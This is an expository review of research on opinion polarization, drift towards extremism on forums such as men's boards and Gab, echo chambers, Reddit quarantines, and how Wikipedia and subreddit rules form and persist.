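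Each simulated user remembers the last 50 attitudes it read and the last 25 it expressed. Its in-group is everyone whose remembered posts are closer than average to its own view, and everyone else is its out-group. Before posting, it tries out a small random change to its view. It tends to adopt the change if the new view is closer to the in-group, further from the out-group, or more consistent with what it has said before.

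Users also face a penalty for posting outside the "Overton window", the range of opinion that counts as acceptable. The platform sets one fixed window, and the views users have recently encountered form a second, moving one. Three outcomes are possible: consensus; constrained polarization, in which users form opposed clusters inside the platform's window; and runaway polarization, in which the clusters move beyond it.

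The outcome depends partly on the width of the platform's window, how evenly the two topics share attention, and the users' psychology. When attention is fairly even, a window of medium width tends to produce consensus, and a wide one tends to produce constrained polarization. A very narrow window can lead to runaway polarization, because views drift out of it by chance. If nearly all new threads are about one topic, runaway polarization tends to follow whatever the width. In a test of 16 combinations of settings, runaway polarization occurred in at least 80% of runs when two or more of three conditions held, and in fewer than 1% otherwise: lopsided attention, little desire to be consistent with oneself, and little pull towards the in-group.

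Klingborg and colleagues then tested remedies. Narrowing the window raised the rate of runaway polarization by 83%. Much higher penalties, more balanced attention and prominent moderates each prevented most cases. Once runaway polarization had set in, higher penalties reversed it about half the time and prominent moderates reversed it every time. In the simulation, however, every user counts the moderates as in-group, which in effect pulls everyone directly towards the centre, so their success is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers acknowledge that polarization may leave nobody whom both sides trust.

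Even the successful remedies often changed only what users posted. Each simulated user has two identities with separate attitudes, as someone might speak differently as a parent and as an activist. When the penalties rose or the moderates appeared, users switched to the milder identity and kept the extreme attitude without expressing it. If real people do this, a researcher who counts posts will report a recovery that hasn't happened. Longer memories made runaway polarization less likely, which is mildly encouraging for communities that keep archives and read them.

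These results all come from simulations. Klingborg and colleagues say that the psychological weights are hard to estimate from data, and they treat their conclusions about remedies as hypotheses to test. Their simulated users also never discover that a belief is harmful or false.

### Talking to people who already agree

In experiments on real groups, like-minded people tend to hold a more extreme view after discussion than before it, which averaging rules out. This tendency is called group polarization. More than 200 studies had found it by 1995, according to *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995).

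In an early experiment, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni (1969) asked French students about their attitudes to Charles de Gaulle and to Americans. The students answered alone, discussed each statement in small groups until they agreed on an answer, then answered alone again. A review by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude (1973), *Group-Induced Extremization*, gives the averages on a scale from −3 to +3. Approval of de Gaulle rose from 0.90 to 1.18, and the rating of Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09. The shift persisted in the students' final private answers, so they were not just going along with the group in public. Attitudes to a leader or a nation are closer to values than most of what laboratories study, but a private answer given soon after a discussion is weak evidence of what someone will think a year later.

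A group's average opinion can become more extreme without its members becoming more extreme. Lamm and colleagues give the example of four people at +5, +2, +1 and −2, where 0 is neutral. Their average is 1.5. If discussion moves the dissenter from −2 to 0 and nobody else changes, the average rises to 2.0, but the average distance from neutral falls from 2.5 to 2.0. Lamm and colleagues suspected that much of the early evidence came from minorities giving in to majorities in this way. That can't explain all of it, because David Myers and George Bishop found in one experiment that individuals became more extreme too. In that experiment, 76% of the arguments favoured the side that was already dominant.

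Psychologists have two main explanations for why like-minded groups move further in the direction they already lean. The first is that people respond to arguments. Each member arrives knowing some of the arguments, mostly those for the side they lean towards. When the members pool what they know, each hears new reasons for the view they already held and few against it. This explanation is supported by evidence that people shift when they read others' arguments without being told what position the others hold. The second is social comparison. People like to be a little further than average in the direction their group admires, so when they find out that the others agree with them more than they had thought, they move further to stay ahead. Evidence for this is that people shift when they see only the spread of others' answers, without any discussion.

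The two explanations have different implications for a group that talks for years. If arguments cause the shift, it should fade once everyone has heard them all, and someone could correct it by supplying the missing arguments, as MacAskill wants AI systems to do. If the shift instead happens because everyone wants to be slightly ahead of the average, the average can keep moving, and new arguments won't stop it.

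Experimenters have tested the two explanations against each other by dividing groups evenly between two opposed sides. Social comparison predicts that the sides will move apart, whereas an exchange of unfamiliar arguments should bring them together. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports that in two experiments with 455 undergraduates, the sides moved much closer together, a far larger shift than like-minded groups typically make towards an extreme. This favours the argument explanation, but it did not end the dispute. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, researchers who thought arguments were sufficient to explain the shift were answering critics who held that comparison supplies the motive and arguments only make the shift easier. Brauer and colleagues describe abundant support for both explanations.

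Members may also radicalize themselves by repeating their own views. Brauer and colleagues formed 35 groups of four students who broadly agreed on five political issues, such as military spending. The students met in pairs for a minute at a time, on a schedule that separately varied how often each one stated a view on an issue and how often they heard someone else's. Students who stated their view more often became more extreme. The effect was stronger where members took up and repeated each other's arguments. A second experiment confirmed this by telling some groups to do so and others to avoid it. No student stated their view on an issue more than six times. Regulars on an old political forum may have stated theirs thousands of times, but nobody knows whether the effect keeps growing.

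In a more recent British experiment, described by Starnini and colleagues, people discussed immigration policy over Zoom. Like-minded groups became more extreme in their opinions and more hostile to the other side, while politically mixed groups became less hostile. The effect of discussion therefore depends heavily on who takes part. Organisers of a citizens' assembly can mix the groups, but forum members choose whom they talk to, and field data are needed to show whether forums become more extreme over the years.

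### The same start, different endings

Each community has only one history, so nobody can see how its discussions might otherwise have gone. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this problem by running several histories of a music market at once. The 14,341 participants, recruited mostly through a website for teenagers, chose what to listen to from 48 pop songs by unknown bands, rated the songs they heard, and downloaded the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were split among eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world.

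The worlds produced different hits. Popular songs were more popular, and unpopular ones less so, than among independent listeners, who chose without seeing the counts. In a second experiment, the researchers strengthened the social signal by listing songs in order of popularity, and both the inequality between songs and the differences between worlds increased. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent listeners. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any level of success.

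Within any one world, the listeners appeared to agree about which songs were good. Salganik and colleagues point out that someone who saw only that world would think, in retrospect, that the songs' success had been predictable. A population that finished a long reflection would also see only one outcome, so it could not tell whether it would have reached the same conclusions if different people had spoken first.

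False information about popularity can also become true. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, the experimenters showed participants an inverted version of the songs' popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not become real for the market as a whole.

Downloading a song is very different from forming a moral conviction. Participants took part once, gave no reasons and had nothing at stake. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where advertising and critics also play a part. In a deliberation, arguments might counteract chance early leads, or might just give people reasons for the view that was already ahead. We can't tell which from the experiment, but it shows that groups of well-meaning participants can start from identical conditions and still reach different results.

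### How large must a determined minority be?

In the averaging model above, one person who never changed their opinion eventually brought the whole group to share it. When people have to choose between distinct alternatives, a minority may need to reach a certain size before it has any lasting effect. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) looked for this threshold in ten online groups of 20 to 30 people, with 194 participants in all.

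In each round, the software paired people at random and showed both the same photograph of a face. Each person typed a name for the face and earned money if the two names matched or lost money if they didn't. Nobody knew how large the group was or saw any choices but their own and their partner's. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name, to see whether the others would switch.

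The confederates failed in the five groups where they made up less than 25% of the population. On average, only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25% to 31% of the population, and between 72% and 100% of the other participants switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

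The confederates offered no reasons for the new name, and participants switched because it had become more likely to pay. The researchers' model assumes that people choose whichever name has the best expected reward given their last dozen or so encounters. In large populations, it predicts a threshold of 24.3%. The threshold varies with how many encounters people remember, and Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not universal. Other theoretical work had suggested 10%, and studies of women in corporate leadership had suggested about 30%.

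Norms, such as how to address a newcomer or which jokes are acceptable, often resemble the names in this game because people follow them partly to fit in. Values may be much harder to overturn than these names, which participants had settled on only minutes earlier and had no attachment to. When the researchers simulated people biased towards the existing convention, the minority needed to overturn it was only slightly larger, but the simulation did not include people with real convictions.

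If a similar threshold applied to a forum, it would presumably depend on whom members encounter. A quarter of the people who post might be a very small fraction of those who read. A faction could reach the threshold by recruiting or by posting more than everyone else. Centola and colleagues raise the possibility of governments planting people in online communities for this purpose.

### How well do the models match real people?

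Most opinion models show that a few simple rules can produce a familiar pattern, such as a split into two camps. They don't show that real splits form this way. Starnini and colleagues therefore distinguish calibration (estimating a model's settings from data) from validation (checking its predictions).

Experiments support some of the models' rules better than others. People do tend to move towards views they hear, as averaging assumes, but in one set of experiments they most often kept their own view, less often compromised, and least often adopted the other person's view. Their choice depended on how confident both people were. The distance between their opinions hardly mattered, although the bounded-confidence model predicts that it should. But in an experiment on redistributing wealth, people moved closer to someone they felt close to, which supports that model.

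The evidence that people move away from opponents is weaker still. Károly Takács and colleagues tested whether disagreement or dislike drives people's opinions apart, and found no reliable effect. A later study found weak signs of it, but only when strong disagreement and ideological difference occurred together. In a field experiment on Twitter, some conservatives became more conservative after a bot showed them opposing posts. The effect may therefore be real in some settings, but Klingborg and colleagues build it into every simulated user. Runaway polarization appears most readily in their simulations when the push away from the out-group is strong. Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache showed experimentally that an exchange of one-sided arguments can explain polarization without any such push. It can also be impossible to tell the mechanisms apart by observing how opinions change. Someone who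 starts on the negative side and becomes more negative after hearing a mildly negative opinion may be reacting against that opinion or may be encouraged by it.

At the scale of whole societies, a model in which people copy a randomly chosen neighbour reproduces how vote shares varied among American counties from 1980 to 2012. The model's success does not establish that Americans decide how to vote this way.

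Long-running surveys are a harder test of the models. In the European Social Survey, where many questions use a scale from 0 to 10, the distribution of answers varies less from year to year than between countries or topics. Yet in surveys that follow the same individuals, people often change their answers. Many of the distributions have five peaks, one in the middle, one at each end and one on each side in between, and they rarely resemble either consensus or a clean split. Starnini and colleagues report that researchers have tested their models too little against these data.

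If people averaged everyone's views equally and had no attachment to their own first views, opinions would have formed a single peak long ago. If a deliberating population behaved like these national ones, many members could change their minds over a decade while the overall mix of views stayed roughly the same. But national populations don't deliberate in an organised way, and none of the experiments described here kept a group talking for close to a decade.

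## Do long-running forums drift towards extremes?

The strongest case that long discussion ends in extremism comes from discussion boards about men's issues, which have been active for well over a decade. For *The Evolution of the Manosphere Across the Web*, Horta Ribeiro, Blackburn and colleagues (2020) collected 28.8 million posts from six independent forums and 51 subreddits, and sorted the boards into five movements. Pickup artists trade techniques for seducing women. Men's rights activists campaign on matters such as divorce and custody law. Men Going Their Own Way (MGTOW) urge men to give up on women. Incels, short for "involuntary celibates", are mostly young men who feel rejected by women and rage against them. The fifth movement, centred on r/TheRedPill, mixes ideas from several of the others.

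Pickup artists and men's rights activists dominated the manosphere until about 2011. The Red Pill and Men Going Their Own Way (MGTOW) boards grew over the next five years, and from 2016 incels and MGTOW were the most prominent groups. The newer movements were more abusive and misogynistic than the older ones. The word "incel" has also changed its meaning. *The Radicalization Pipeline* (Bertani, Ratkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) dates it to 1997 and reports that it first described a support network for people of all genders who struggled with dating. In 2017, Reddit banned r/Incels under its policy on content that calls for violence.

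### How strong is the evidence from the men's boards?

To measure hostility, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used Perspective, a Google model, to score each post's toxicity from 0 to 1, and counted how many of the post's words appear on a list of misogynistic terms. Both measures rose sharply on the MGTOW boards in the mid-2010s and on the incel boards from 2016. By 2019, posts from both movements were about as toxic as those on Gab, a social network with few limits on speech and a largely right-wing membership.

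But the older pickup forums stayed at a toxicity of about 0.20 for most of their existence. So the network as a whole became more extreme partly because activity shifted to newer, harsher boards, and partly because two of the movements became harsher themselves. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did not calculate how much each contributed.

Both measures have weaknesses. Perspective can be fooled, may be racially biased, and may respond to differences in style or post length between boards. The word list gave Rooshv, a pickup forum that turned towards the far right, scores similar to those of Reddit in general, even though the Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors hate groups, had listed Rooshv as notoriously misogynistic by 2012. The word list comes closer to measuring values but seems less reliable.

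To study migration, the researchers looked for people who commented on one movement's subreddits in one year and on another's in the next. More than 30% of MGTOW's commenters in 2012, and more than 20% in 2013, had commented on men's rights boards the year before. About a tenth of the Red Pill and MGTOW commenters in 2012 had previously commented on pickup boards. These percentages are shares of the newer community, so if the older one was much larger, only a small share of its commenters may have moved.

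"Migration" overstates this, because it includes people who kept posting on the old boards. The number of active accounts on the men's rights subreddits stayed fairly stable after 2013 while other movements overtook them. In their early years, the incels overlapped less with other movements than MGTOW or the Red Pill did. In 2013, about 5% of incel commenters had been on pickup boards the year before, compared with about 2% in a baseline of random Reddit users. All these figures come from Reddit, because it is hard to match people across separate forums.

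### What happens to people who join?

Bertani and colleagues followed 195 active members of r/Incels across Reddit, before and after their first contribution to that board. On average, the members' posts and comments became more toxic after they joined, including on boards about everyday subjects. Hate speech became more common in the posts they wrote to start threads but less common in their comments, which made up 95% of what they wrote.

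These people were more toxic than other users before they joined, so the board partly attracted people who already fitted in. They might also have become more toxic without it. In *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, Blumer and Kleinberg (2024) found that Reddit users in general who began commenting after the mid-2010s became more toxic the longer they stayed. Bertani and colleagues compared the incels with a single fixed toxicity level for other users, so their comparison can't show whether the incels changed faster than everyone else.

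After the ban, many incels gathered on an independent forum, Incels.is. *Close to Human-Level Agreement* (Matter, Schirmer and colleagues, 2024) classified 33,028 of its 6.9 million posts, most of them with a language model checked against human coders. It labelled 15.7% as violent, a category that includes threats, implied violence and wishes to harm oneself. That share rose slightly over time. It also rose within individual members' posts, particularly among the more engaged, which is better evidence than the overall rise that people who stayed changed. Violent language about groups in general became more common, but violent language aimed at particular people and talk of self-harm became less common.

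Members' accounts suggest that recruitment works partly by selection. *Why I Took the Blackpill* (2026) analyses 60 Incels.is posts, and the replies to them, about how members came to accept the "blackpill", the incel movement's fatalistic doctrine about looks. *Red Flags and Cherry Picking* (2026) summarises research on such stories, which begin with isolation and worries about appearance and end with a sense of clarity and belonging. It describes the process as a filter that concentrates the most susceptible people. Survivorship bias limits this evidence, because people who considered and rejected the doctrine are unlikely to write about it on Incels.is.

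### Splinter groups

Extremist movements are often said to splinter, with small radical factions breaking away from a milder majority. De Kock (2024), in *Jointly modelling the evolution of social structure and language in online communities*, looked for signs of this in the men's subreddits, using monthly data on which of 33,880 users took part in the same threads and which used the same uncommon words. Her model gives each user a position based on both, so users are close together if they talk to the same people in similar language.

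Combining language with information about threads predicted where people would post next slightly better than language alone. The combination put 73.4% of pairs of communities in the right order for a given user, compared with 72.2% for language alone. This suggests that social ties carry some information that vocabulary doesn't.

De Kock then divided the users into 50 clusters and measured how closely each cluster's language was associated with 39 words for physical violence. Within each movement, she found larger, milder clusters and smaller, more violent ones. A movement that had splintered would show this pattern, but so would one that had always had a violent fringe. Her data cover only April to December 2018, which is too short to tell the two apart.

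Gab also became more extreme within about two years. *From Welcome New Gabbers to the Pittsburgh Synagogue Shooting* (2019) describes how its users moved from early community-building to far-right politics, while their antisemitic language intensified. *Hate begets Hate* (2019) compares the site's language each month with that of its most hateful users and that of its non-hateful users. From around May 2017, it was closer to the language of the hateful users. Old members could have picked up the hateful language, or new members could have brought it with them.

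### Is there a general tendency?

Decades of online comments suggest that long discussion does not make people hostile by itself. *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time* (Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues, 2024) applied Perspective to about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years. On Usenet, a discussion system older than the web, between 5% and 9% of comments in the sampled newsgroups from 1989 to 2005 were toxic. In the later samples from Reddit, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, between 1% and 9% were. The clearest exceptions were Gab, at 13%, and Voat, at up to 19%.

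Avalle and colleagues found that longer threads contained a larger share of toxic comments on almost every platform, but that toxicity stayed mostly level from the beginning of a thread to the end. Longer threads may be more toxic because some subjects attract both long arguments and rude ones. The time between a thread's first and last comments generally made no difference to its toxicity.

This is good evidence against inevitable decline on the internet as a whole, but weaker evidence about any one community, because Avalle and colleagues compared threads and platforms rather than following the same boards from year to year. A few boards could become much more extreme without changing a platform's average. Perspective was trained mainly on recent writing and may miss the insults of the 1990s, although when the researchers simulated such errors, the result was affected for only one of the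 four Usenet samples.

Blumer and Kleinberg followed individual users, using 123 million comments by a random sample of a million Reddit users and 122 million edits to Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before about 2013, users of both sites tended to become less toxic the longer they stayed. After that, they tended to become more toxic, though on Wikipedia this appeared only among less active accounts. When the researchers used Reddit downvotes as their measure instead, the reversal came around 2015.

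A law of drift would not easily explain why the direction changed. The similar timing on two very different sites suggests a cause outside both, but Blumer and Kleinberg did not identify one. They also found that the most active users were the most toxic on Reddit and the least toxic on Wikipedia, and that these differences were present from users' first comments. So the people who come to dominate a discussion may be better or worse behaved than average, depending on the site.

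### Why do studies of echo chambers disagree?

In an echo chamber, people interact mostly with those who already agree with them. Many researchers blame echo chambers for extremism, partly because of the laboratory evidence on group polarization, but they disagree about how common echo chambers are online.

De Francisci Morales, Monti and Starnini (2021), in *No echo in the chambers of political interactions on Reddit*, looked for an echo chamber on r/politics, Reddit's largest political board, during the 2016 American election. They identified supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton by who posted on each candidate's board, then analysed 716,765 replies between them on r/politics. Clinton supporters sent 72% of their replies to Trump supporters, while Trump supporters sent only 62% of theirs to one another. Overall, the odds of a reply were about 20% higher when two people supported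 different candidates. Replies to opponents were also slightly more negative in tone than replies to allies.

But r/politics was where the two sides met. Only about a quarter of the 121,046 supporters the researchers had identified wrote anything there that year. The rules of r/The_Donald, by contrast, restricted it to Trump supporters and threatened dissenters with removal. Someone who posted only on that board was in an echo chamber on Reddit, but does not appear in the r/politics results. So a study could correctly find an echo chamber on r/The_Donald even if another correctly found none on r/politics.

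How much people interact with those who agree with them also depends on the kind of interaction. De Francisci Morales and colleagues discuss an earlier study of Twitter, in which the odds of contact between people who agreed were 1.7 to 2.3 times what chance would predict for retweets, but only 1.2 to 1.3 times for mentions. People usually retweet what they agree with, but they may mention someone to argue. On Twitter and Facebook, people choose whom to follow or befriend, while on Reddit they mainly choose a subject. De Francisci Morales and colleagues suggest this may make echo chambers more likely on social networks than on forums.

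Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of topic. Another Twitter study found echo chambers around controversial topics but not around others. Some also comes from how researchers define like-mindedness. If they count all Trump supporters as like-minded, a conversation between a moderate supporter and an extremist one looks like an echo chamber, but it would look like a debate on a finer scale. Someone who hears only one side on a forum may also hear the other from newspapers or family, which studies of a single site miss. Some researchers who looked at people's whole media diet doubted that echo chambers narrow it much.

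Contact with opponents does not seem to be enough to prevent polarization, since it was common on r/politics in the same year that political activity on Reddit moved sharply towards the extremes. Such contact also makes a rise in toxicity harder to interpret. Avalle and colleagues found that longer threads tended to have more toxicity and a wider mix of political leanings, so a rise could mean that like-minded people are radicalizing one another or that people who disagree have started talking.

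### What did bans and quarantines change?

Reddit could restrict or close any of the men's subreddits, so none was entirely unguided. When it banned r/Incels in November 2017, incels set up Incels.is within hours. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report an average toxicity of about 0.2 on the incel subreddits at the time of the ban and about 0.3 on the new forum. Members may have become angrier, or the milder ones may have stayed on Reddit, where other incel boards were still open. The new forum may also have kept posts that Reddit moderators would have removed.

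Reddit also uses a milder measure called quarantine. A quarantined board stays open, but visitors must click through a warning, and its posts no longer appear in search results or in feeds that aren't based on subscriptions. Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*, studied the quarantines of r/TheRedPill in 2018 and r/The_Donald in 2019. They used the six months before each quarantine to project what would have happened without it, compared this projection with what happened in the next six months, and checked the changes against 100 other boards popular with the same users.

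| Change after the quarantine | r/TheRedPill | r/The_Donald |
|---|---|---|
| New users | down 80% | down 58% |
| Posts and comments | down 52% | up 4%, within the normal range for similar boards |
| Misogynistic or racist words | no significant change in misogynistic words | no significant change in racist words |

The quarantines greatly reduced recruitment but did not noticeably change how members talked. Reddit had told r/TheRedPill's moderators that it would lift the quarantine if the community showed a sustained reduction in misogyny, so members knew what Reddit wanted and had a reason to comply, at least in public. When Reddit later banned r/The_Donald, it noted that the community had not reformed.

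Two boards over six months provide limited evidence. The researchers also relied on fixed word lists, which could have missed a change in vocabulary because men's boards coin new insults quickly. Still, the results suggest that an outside authority can limit a community's growth more easily than it can change the people already there. If newcomers drive much of a community's change, a quarantine could affect its values over several years, but six months would be too short to see that effect.

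### Which conditions go with drift?

Researchers chose most of these communities because they had already become notorious. None of these researchers took a random sample of old forums and counted how many became more extreme, so we don't know how common drift is. The cases do suggest conditions that may make drift more likely.

The best-supported condition for drift towards extremes is having rival communities that people can easily join. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues showed that harsher movements shared many of their early users with milder ones, and that activity shifted towards the harsher movements over time. They did not show that competition for members caused the harshness. Boards might become more extreme to stand out, or people who already held extreme views might find a board that suits them.

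A shared grievance is not enough to make a forum as extreme as the incel and MGTOW boards. Incels often begin accounts of their own radicalization with a grievance, but all the men's movements have one, and the men's rights activists' boards remained considerably less toxic. It is unknown whether a grievance is necessary, because these studies did not include a comparable set of old forums without one.

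Light moderation often accompanies high toxicity, as on Gab and Voat. Usenet was also hard to moderate, but its toxicity was close to that of the large modern platforms.

Forums may become more extreme because moderates leave as discussion hardens. This is plausible but largely untested in these communities. De Kock presents it as a consequence of group polarization, and it would explain why small clusters are more violent, but none of the studies of men's boards measured whether moderates were more likely to leave. On r/Brexit, the strength of people's views did not predict who came back, though that board was open to both sides and may have worked differently. Researchers could test the idea by comparing the last posts of people who left with the posts of those who stayed, on boards that later became extreme and on boards that didn't.

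## How are a community's rules made, and can later members change them?

A community's written rules can outlast the people who wrote them, leaving later members to work under norms they didn't help choose. If those members can't change the norms, the founders' mistakes will be hard to correct in a deliberation that lasts for generations.

A rule's text, interpretation or enforcement can change. Suppose a forum has the rule "No medical advice". Members may rewrite it to exempt doctors. They may keep the wording but start counting people's descriptions of their own treatment as advice. Or moderators may start deleting violations they used to overlook. A researcher who reads only the rule page will notice only the first change.

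### English Wikipedia's oldest rules

In *The Evolution of Wikipedia's Norm Network* (2016), Heaberlin and DeDeo mapped the pages where English Wikipedia's editors had set out and discussed their norms over fifteen years. Starting from "Assume good faith", they followed links between these pages and found 1,976 pages joined by 17,235 links. Editors had labelled 56 as policies, which everyone should normally follow, and 113 as guidelines, which allow occasional exceptions (the paper calls both "policy"). Most of the other pages are essays, in which editors offer advice or opinions.

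A page's centrality is a measure of its importance in the network. It is the chance of finding a reader on that page after many steps, if the reader clicks links at random but has a 15% chance at each step of jumping to a random page instead. Suppose there are only three pages, B and C each link to A, and A links to B. The reader will be on A about 49% of the time, on B 46% and on C 5%. B ranks close to A because its one incoming link comes from the page the reader visits most. No page links to C, so the reader gets there only by a random jump. Real readers are less predictable, and the correlation between a page's centrality and its share of page views was only 0.32, compared with 0.72 between its centrality and the number of people who had edited it.

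Pages' centrality changed very little between 2001 and 2015, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two years. All twenty of the most central pages in 2015 existed by the end of 2006, and eleven dated from before 2004, when the number of active editors (those making at least five edits a month) was below 3% of its later peak. The twenty include the rules that articles should be neutral and verifiable, and that editors should seek consensus and be civil.

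Most policies were also written before most editors joined. Over half of the policy pages existed by May 2005, before the active population reached 20% of its peak, and over 80% existed by March 2007, when the population peaked. Less than a third of the essays and other non-policy pages had been written by then. So people who joined later mostly wrote commentary on existing rules.

A new page has trouble catching up because pages gain links roughly in proportion to the links they already have. Pages with fewer than 100 incoming links gained 12.7% a year on average. At that rate, over five years a page with 50 links would grow to about 91 and a page with 10 to about 18, widening the gap from 40 links to 73. Pages with fewer than ten links grew more slowly, at 10.6%. But many old pages never became important, and age alone was a poor predictor of centrality.

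This is evidence of entrenchment, since a page written in 2010 had little chance of displacing one from 2002, whatever its merits. It does not show whether the early norms were good. Heaberlin and DeDeo suggest that the first editors' policies may have worked well, or that later editors may have joined because they already agreed with them. But founders can also write rules that suit themselves. If the first editors were mostly students with flexible hours, for example, they might have adopted norms that favour quick replies to criticism, which would disadvantage later editors with less flexible hours. The network would look much the same in all three cases.

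The method detects new pages and links, but not the pages' content. Editors could have completely rewritten a policy without affecting its centrality, as long as the links stayed in place. The data also leave out any page that had disappeared by August 2015, which may make the early rules look more durable than they were.

### Do other Wikipedias end up with the same rules?

English Wikipedia might be unusual, so *Rules and Rule-Making in the Five Largest Wikipedias* (Hwang and Shaw, 2022) compared its rules with those of the French, German, Japanese and Spanish editions, from each edition's founding to the end of 2020. The study found 780 rule pages, 313 of them in English. In all five editions, members wrote most of the rules early. Edits to a typical rule peaked around the fifth year and then declined, while a growing share of the editing took place on talk pages, where members discuss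 the rules. By the end of 2020, about 60% of rule-related edits on Spanish Wikipedia were to the rules themselves, compared with 10% to 40% on the other four.

More discussion and less rewriting could mean that members are content with the rules and are working out how to apply them, or that they have given up trying to change them. Keegan and Fiesler (2017), in *The Evolution and Consequences of Peer Producing Wikipedia's Rules*, found a similar shift in 725,000 edits to English Wikipedia's rules and rule discussions, and interpreted it as declining flexibility to change the older rules. Edit counts don't show which explanation is right.

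The five sets of rules slowly diverged, and most of the divergence had happened by about the fifth year. Hwang and Shaw counted pages as versions of the same rule if Wikipedia's links between languages connected them. All five editions shared 221 of the 780 pages (28%), while 259 pages had no equivalent in any other edition. These page counts overstate the similarity, because a rule shared by all five editions is counted five times. The 221 pages amount to only about 44 rules, compared with 259 that exist in a single edition. But English and German account for many of the unique rules, and some rules may only look unique because nobody has added the link.

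The communities did not arrive at their shared rules independently, so the overlap is little evidence that people who deliberate tend to converge. At least 16 of the 29 rules that Japanese Wikipedia adopted in its first year began as translations from English. The unique rules are better evidence of what communities do on their own, but Hwang and Shaw did not analyse what those rules require, and a rule about how to format dates would reveal little about anyone's values. The links also don't show whether editions interpret a shared rule the same way, since five editions may all have a page on neutrality and disagree about what counts as neutral.

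### Who decides which pages count as policy?

According to English Wikipedia, its policies and guidelines are "intended to reflect the consensus of the community". *Templates and sovereignty* (Jankowski, Celis Bueno and colleagues, 2026) examines how pages become policies or guidelines. A page's status appears in a banner at the top, which an editor adds by typing a short piece of code called a template. The researchers chose 15 prominent rules, three each from the Arabic, Dutch, English, French and Spanish editions, and looked for moments when someone set, changed or disputed a rule's status.

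Ten of the 15 rules had only 35 such moments in total, involving 32 people. Typically, one editor created the page and one or two others added or changed the banner, with little or no argument. About half of the rules reached their final status within a year of the first edit, and 11 of the 15 had reached it by 2011.

More people took part when editors disagreed, but still very few for sites of this size. On Spanish Wikipedia, about 70 people voted on the status of a rule about deleting articles, and 38 voted on the status of one about reliable sources. The longest dispute was about the English page on reliable sources. Forty people joined the discussions over two days, and a later survey of 40 people left the question open. The dispute ended soon after Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales changed the page's status banner himself. Editors had settled the page's status as a guideline by 2009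 but changed its content most between 2011 and 2020, so the page had authority well before they finished deciding what it should require.

Jankowski and colleagues conclude that these small groups determined the community's consensus while claiming to reflect it. This may be too strong. Other editors could have removed or disputed the banners, but most banners stayed for years, which suggests that people accepted them. This evidence is weak, though, because a newcomer who sees an official-looking notice may assume that the matter is closed. The sample is also small and excludes rules from before 2005, such as the one on neutrality, and editors may have conferred in private.

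The study covers changes in a rule's formal status and editors' reasons for them, but not later enforcement. Even so, it gives reason for caution about Zent and colleagues' proposal that AI developers treat a community's rules as a first statement of what its members want. An official policy may record what three people thought in 2006 and may have gone unchallenged since.

### Borrowed rules

Founders rarely write their rules from scratch. Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, interviewed 40 leaders of 34 communities. These were subreddits, fan wikis on Fandom, and servers in the Fediverse, a network of independent social media sites that exchange posts. Few leaders had worked out a set of rules when they started. Most looked for other communities' rules and used those as a template.

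Some Fediverse leaders copied another server's entire set of rules and never changed it. They often copied the rules of mastodon.social, the largest server running the Mastodon software, which the software's creator hosts. These leaders often wanted to reassure the people who ran other servers, because any server can block all contact with another. A rule copied for this reason shows that the founder wanted to be accepted, but it may show little about what the members value.

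Leaders on Reddit and Fandom were more likely to adapt what they borrowed, partly to distinguish their community from its neighbours. For instance, one moderator runs two question-and-answer subreddits, one with strict rules for serious discussion and the other with loose rules for casual discussion. The same person could happily use both. So two communities with different rules may have divided up the work without disagreeing about values.

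How much say later members had depended partly on the platform. Fediverse leaders pay for their own servers and mostly made decisions alone. On Fandom, small groups of administrators decided, while some Reddit moderators consulted members through surveys and polls. None of the communities gave members a binding way to change the rules, although some Reddit moderators feared that valued contributors would leave if nobody listened to them. Kiene and colleagues interviewed only leaders of surviving communities. They also deliberately chose communities whose rules resembled other communities' rules, so the interviews can't show how common copying is.

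*The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg, 2026) used archived rule pages to trace the rules of 2,281 subreddits from 2011 to 2023. Subreddits tended to adopt the kinds of rule that subreddits on similar topics already had, especially rules about which posts belong there. A subreddit was more likely to adopt another's rule against off-topic posts if they shared a moderator, but this did not hold for rules against harassment. Sharing many ordinary users never made adoption significantly more likely, and it made adoption less likely for several kinds of rule. Moderators therefore seem to carry rules between subreddits sometimes, while ordinary members don't seem to. This is an inference from the pattern of adoption, because the researchers could not observe moderators talking to one another.

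### Do rules accumulate?

Van Koevering and colleagues' figures suggest that regulation on Reddit tends to get heavier but can also get lighter. They used a language model to sort rules into twelve categories, such as spam or hate speech, and then grouped subreddits into seven types according to which categories their rules covered. Subreddits that changed type moved towards heavier regulation 1,160 times and towards lighter regulation 796 times. The researchers describe this history as a drift towards "irreversible bureaucratization", but about four in ten of these moves were towards lighter regulation, which "irreversible" would rule out.

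Much of the trend came from new communities. In each year from 2011 to 2013, 37% to 51% of the subreddits whose rules first appeared in the archive had very few rules. Later subreddits were more likely to start with a ready-made set, usually about civility or which posts were allowed. Reddit as a whole can therefore become more regulated through turnover among communities rather than members, even if no existing subreddit adds a rule.

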